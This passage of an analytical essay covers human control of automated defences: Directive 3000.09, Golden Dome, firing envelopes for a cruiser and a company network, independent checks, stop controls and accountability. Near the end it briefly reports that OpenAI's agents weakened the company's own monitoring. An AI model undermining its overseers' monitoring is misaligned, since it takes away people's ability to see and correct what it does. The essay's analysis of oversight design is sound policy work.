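A country that puts interceptors in orbit would find it especially hard to prove that its aims are limited. Interceptors circle the Earth, so a fleet bought to stop North Korean missiles would also pass over China, whose new missile silos lie at about the same latitude as North Korea.

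In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilising, and China's foreign ministry later urged the United States to abandon it. Some of this is presumably propaganda, since both countries have missile defences of their own. But Russia has also spent money on new weapons, several of which President Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence, including the Avangard hypersonic glider.

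Their fear may exaggerate what a shield could achieve. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss the worry that advanced AI could enable a missile defence to stop every missile, and cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome an attacker's countermeasures. Nobody planning a first strike could be confident of stopping all 30 surviving missiles, and the risk of losing a city to just one of them should deter a sensible leader, even one with a shield.

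Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. They also suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built out of fear for its leadership, is a precedent. If Golden Dome led China to keep more missiles ready to launch on warning, Chinese officers might have only minutes to recognise a false alarm like the one a faulty chip caused in 1980.

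## Which rules and designs keep fast defences under human control?

The best-known rules on autonomous weapons are American, and they are less strict for defences against fast attacks than for other weapons. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Much of the practical control therefore comes from limits that engineers and commanders set before a system goes into operation.

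### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Aegis in Auto-Special mode and Patriot in automatic mode both fit that definition.

Every such weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

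A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have prevented the Patriot's accidental launch at the American F/A-18 in 2003.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces field them. Defences against fast attacks are the main exception. A system doesn't need this approval if an operator supervises it, it selects only materiel targets (objects, not people), and it protects a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A similar exception covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones.

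Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all seem to qualify for the exception from review, though they still have to meet the requirements on testing, controls and human judgement. The exception is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles, since the review would add little to decades of experience. But a fighter jet with two people inside is presumably also a materiel target, so restricting the exception to weapons that target objects does not protect friendly aircrews.

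The exception covers "local defense", a term that hardly fits protecting a whole country from orbit. So Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would probably need the senior review if they fired automatically.

The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, whether the software isolates a server or strikes back at an attacker's computer. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA either. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This would matter for missile defence, where one program may choose targets for many launchers.

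### The revision and the defence bill

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

Congress may add more detailed rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or end an engagement, have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and record how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. This record could supply some of the missing data on mistaken engagements,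 although the public might never see it.

The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (still a bill on 8 December 2026), has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the previous year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, for which weapon, why and for how long.

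These rules need people to apply them. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were still incomplete in April. Liang notes that the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to buy counter-drone weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to shorten the approval process.

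The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has limited relevance to automated defences. In early 2026 the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". A restriction on language models would not affect Phalanx's targeting criteria, which are written rules, but it could affect future software that uses such a model to identify tracks or recommend launches.

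The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or block its use. This makes sense for a missile defence, because otherwise the supplier, or a hacker who got into its network, could switch the defence off during an attack. But it also means that the government can't rely on a supplier to enforce limits on automatic fire and has to set those limits itself.

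### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include existing air defences. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It also proposed using them only where no civilians are present, and under human supervisors who can intervene in time.

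A Phalanx firing at missiles on the open sea could meet nearly all of these conditions, except perhaps timely intervention, because a crew with two seconds to press a button can hardly intervene effectively. An air defence battery beside a busy airport would have more trouble meeting them, because the ICRC's limits would keep it from firing automatically where airliners fly.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but in July of that year Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress without reaching their main goals, partly because states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. Air defences are part of that difficulty, because a definition broad enough to include a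 drone that hunts soldiers by itself easily includes Phalanx, which navies are unlikely to give up.

The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if that conference had agreed on a new treaty, governments would have needed to ratify it before it bound anyone. For now, the general laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

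### A minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Five seconds falls between a lower limit of about three seconds, which comes from the driver studies, and an upper limit of about ten. For the upper limit, the group cites research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

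The upper limit is the weaker part of the argument. Old position data makes identification harder because the aircraft has moved, but during a five-second pause the radar would keep updating the track, so the operator might well understand the track better by the end. Waiting is still risky, but how risky depends on how fast the target approaches, which the ten-second figure doesn't measure.

The proposal exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as C-RAM and the devices on tanks that destroy rockets within milliseconds. It would also let commanders waive the delay in other urgent cases. The proposal doesn't cover network defence because isolating a computer isn't lethal.

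That leaves few automated defence decisions for the minimum to cover. It would apply to shooting at a boat, a crewed aircraft or perhaps a surveillance drone, but crews usually have far longer than five seconds to decide in those cases. The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes, and the soldiers who shot down the border agency's drone do not seem to have been short of time.

A bigger problem is that the exemption depends on what the target appears to be. The Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 and the Gettysburg's targets were all mistaken for missiles, so the five-second minimum would not have applied to any of those shots. The rule would be more useful in attacks where a machine proposes targets on land and a short wait does little harm.

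### An envelope for a ship

The five-second limit is the same for many situations, but a pre-authorised envelope can set different limits for each and specify what happens when conditions change. The example below uses invented figures for a cruiser escorting an aircraft carrier.

| Limit | What the captain approves in advance |
|---|---|
| Target | Approaching tracks faster than 0.7 km/s that both a radar and an infrared camera detect |
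| Area | Within 30 km of the ship |
| Duration | Four hours, after which the captain must renew it |
| Shots | Two interceptors per track, eight in total |
| Operating conditions | Radar and camera have passed a self-test in the last minute |
| Fallback | If any limit or condition fails, a person approves each launch |
| Slower tracks | A person approves each launch, and must first ask the carrier if IFF is faulty |

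The speed limit should keep the computer from treating a fighter as a target, because an F/A-18 can't fly at 0.7 kilometres per second. The missiles that fly faster than that are also the ones that leave the crew the least time.

Suppose IFF has failed and a friendly fighter appears 25 kilometres away at 0.2 kilometres per second. The computer is not allowed to fire because the track is too slow. The crew suspects a missile, takes 20 seconds to assess the track and another 15 to get an answer from the carrier. The fighter is still 18 kilometres away when they learn that it is coming in to land.

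The last row matters because people aboard the Gettysburg, not Aegis, decided to fire. An envelope that restricted only the computer would not have saved that fighter. The crew also needs a rule for when the carrier doesn't answer. In that case, the captain could decide alone, knowing that when the IFF system is broken, an aircraft that doesn't reply may well be friendly.

The defence also has time for the same check if the track is a real subsonic missile. At 0.3 kilometres per second, a missile detected at 28 kilometres is still 17.5 kilometres away after those 35 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1 kilometre per second would meet it about 13 kilometres out, leaving time for a second shot at about 9 kilometres.

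A missile flying at 1 kilometre per second would hit the ship before the carrier answered. The computer can fire after about five seconds, once the camera has confirmed the target, and the interceptor meets the missile 11.5 kilometres from the ship.

If radar interference produces a ghost track at that speed, as probably happened with the Patriots in 2003, the infrared camera detects nothing there, so the computer doesn't fire and refers the decision to the crew. A second radar of the same type might have suffered the same interference and confirmed the ghost track.

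The camera is nearly useless in fog, so the envelope then requires human approval even for real missiles. If approval takes ten seconds, the first interceptor meets the missile at 6.5 kilometres instead of 11.5, and a miss leaves practically no time for a second shot. The captain would have to decide in advance whether a false alarm or a missed attack is the greater danger in fog.

A dozen subsonic missiles arriving together would also be hard to handle within this envelope, because a person must approve firing at each one. The captain could ask the carrier whether any friendly aircraft are in the direction of the attack and, if not, let the computer fire at slower tracks there for the next ten minutes. That takes one human decision instead of twelve. Setting the limit of eight automatic shots also takes judgement. The limit stops a faulty computer from emptying the magazine, but an enemy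 could use decoys to draw all eight shots just before the main attack.

### An envelope for a company network

Kang and colleagues borrow the idea of an envelope from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only on certain roads and in certain weather. They write the envelope for a network as

envelope ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

*A* stands for the kinds of computers and accounts, *T* for times, *D* for how sensitive the data is, and *P* for possible responses. The envelope is the set of combinations the company allows. For example, the company might allow the response "isolate" for an office laptop on an ordinary afternoon but not for a customer database during maintenance. A severe ransomware warning can temporarily add combinations, provided recent checks show the relevant systems are still trustworthy.

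For a company with 2,000 laptops, the main limits might be:

| Response | When the software may act alone |
|---|---|
| Slow down logins, or block traffic between laptops | At any time |
| Isolate a laptop | Up to 20 in ten minutes, then an analyst must approve more |
| Isolate the server that takes orders | With two independent signs of attack and an up-to-date calendar of planned work |
| Cancel everyone's credentials | Never; two people must approve |

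Suppose an update to the accounting program reaches all 2,000 laptops one morning and behaves like malware. Without a limit, the defence could cut every employee off the network. With the limit, it isolates 20 laptops, blocks traffic between the rest, and calls an analyst. At $100 for each mistaken isolation, the error costs about $2,000 instead of $200,000.

If the alarm is real, the 20-laptop limit leaves some infected laptops connected while the analyst investigates. The limit is much safer if the system also blocks traffic between laptops, which slows the spread. Most employees can keep working under this milder response because they mainly need to reach servers.

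The calendar of planned work is the network's counterpart to IFF. If it is out of date, the software may recommend isolating the order server but may not isolate it on its own. The software must treat an out-of-date calendar as missing information, not as proof that no work is planned.

### Testing the checks and the stop button

An envelope that requires two checks gains little if both fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests a way to measure this for AI models that write software and test it. The measure is

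ρ = (share of the first system's own mistakes that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted mistakes that it misses)

If ρ is 1, the two fail independently. In the earlier example of two checks on aircraft tracks, the second check missed 10 percent of mistakes in general but 90 percent of those the first check made, so ρ is 9. A navy could estimate ρ in a simulator by comparing how often the second check mistakes a harmless track for a threat when the first check has done so and when it has not.

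Buying the checks from different companies doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Ghanem notes that different companies' models may have learned from the same public data, and cites research which found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. For a network, it is probably better to pair a language model with something that works differently, such as a fixed rule that counts renamed files.

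Kang and colleagues also measure human supervision as the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time, which a company estimates from drills and past alerts. In their example, supervision passes if at least 95 percent of overrides arrive in time. By that standard, if a ship's crew vetoed only 60 of 100 mistaken launches in drills, the captain should plan as though nobody were supervising the system.

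The stop control needs drills too. Kang and colleagues recommend at least two independent ways to halt the software, in case an intruder or a fault disables one. Halting should also remove most of the software's permissions, because an intruder could still exploit a halted agent that has working administrator passwords. Before allowing any reversible action, the company should practise reversing it. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses permission to act alone until a new test succeeds.

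Logs should record what the system detected, which software version acted, what it did and who intervened. They should be stored where the defending software can't change them. This precaution looks more important now that OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's own monitoring.

### Should irreversible actions always need a person?

A simple principle would let machines take reversible actions on their own and reserve irreversible ones for people. It works well for disconnecting laptops from a network, because an analyst can reconnect them in minutes.

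Even in a network, though, whether an action can be reversed depends on how long it lasts. Isolating a hospital's medication server for two minutes may do no harm, but after two hours a patient may have received the wrong dose, and reconnecting the server won't undo that. A reversible action therefore needs a deadline for human review.

The principle that only reversible actions should be automated fails for interceptors. A crew can't bring an interceptor back after launch, so a strict version would forbid automatic launches even against a missile 20 seconds away. But the missile's damage is also irreversible, so reversibility can't be the basis for choosing between launching and waiting when either can kill people.

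It helps somewhat if the crew can destroy an interceptor in flight. In the ship example, the interceptor flies for 11.5 seconds before it meets the fast missile, so the crew could still abort it if they recognised a mistake within perhaps eight seconds. Few crews could rely on this, because they would have only those eight seconds for a check they had no time to make before the launch.

Ghanem lists reversibility as one of five criteria for how much autonomy to allow. The others are the consequences of an error, how little time there is, how easily somebody can verify the decision, and how much an attacker can manipulate it. Applied to the cases in this field, they suggest the following division:

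| Action | Can the defender undo it? | Is there time to ask? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes | Often not | Software |
| Isolate a hospital server | Only if somebody acts quickly | Sometimes | Software if the evidence is strong, with a prompt review |
| Cancel everyone's credentials | With difficulty | Usually | Two people |
| Shoot down a slow, unknown drone | No | Usually | A person |
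| Shoot down a fast missile | No | Often not | Software, within limits approved in advance |
| Attack the apparent source of an intrusion | No | Usually, after blocking the connection | A person, if anyone |

A better principle is that a person should approve any irreversible action whenever there is time. When there isn't, the machine should act alone only if evidence other than its own classification makes it very unlikely that the target is harmless, such as a speed no friendly aircraft can reach or the target's presence in closed airspace. Where there is no such evidence, as near an open airport, the defender has to get more warning time or accept that some attacks will get through.

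### Who answers for a decision made months earlier?

Suppose a captain approves the limits within which a defence system may fire automatically in March, and the system shoots down a friendly aircraft in September. The officer on watch had four seconds to stop it. Blaming that officer would be unfair, but the captain can say that nobody could have foreseen the exact situation, and the manufacturer can say that the system worked as designed.

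Just Security raises the same problem for attacks. In its example, a commander sends drones against a particular group of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. A ship's envelope can also go out of date if an airline changes its route or a new squadron joins the carrier.

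American policy only partly settles who answers for a mistaken interception. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the laws of war, which covers both the captain and the officer on watch. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the memorandum's passage on commanders concerns civil liberties, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't address mistaken interceptions.

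*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can't escape civil liability by pointing out that its AI agent behaved unpredictably. Negligence depends on whether the organisation could foresee that kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Similarly, a captain can foresee that automatic fire may hit a friendly aircraft without foreseeing the particular IFF fault that causes it. Military courts wouldn't necessarily apply the same standard, especially in combat, but it is a sensible one for deciding what a captain should check before signing.

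Kang and colleagues propose a score for how much of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the system:

*L* = α × (1 if the action was outside the envelope) + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × (1 if the organisation neglected a required safeguard)

*P* is the probability that somebody could have overridden the action in time, and the organisation or its regulator chooses the weights α, β and γ. With all the weights set to 1, a mistake inside the envelope scores 0.1 if people could have stopped it nine times out of ten, and 0.9 if they could have stopped it one time in ten. The weights are arbitrary, and Kang and colleagues don't intend the score to determine damages. The score's advantage is that an organisation can't reduce its responsibility by giving an employee a veto without enough time to use it.

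They would also record each party's role, authority, duties and evidence before anything goes wrong. Investigators could then ask which safeguard failed and who could have maintained it. For the Tornado, such a record might have named someone responsible for each of the eight factors the inquiry listed.

An expiry date makes this fairer to the person who signed. If the captain has to renew the envelope every few hours, and whenever the ship changes its software or joins a new group, the system never fires on an approval that is months old. Compulsory renewal when the Gettysburg rejoined its carrier would have given someone a reason to test IFF and ask about planned flights. Because renewal can become a routine signature, the captain should have to record the results of those checks each time.

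The state remains responsible even if no individual deserves punishment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Governments could promise in advance to make such payments when automated defences attack the wrong target. Families would then not have to wait for a court to decide whether the captain, programmer or officer on watch was at fault, and all three might answer investigators more frankly.
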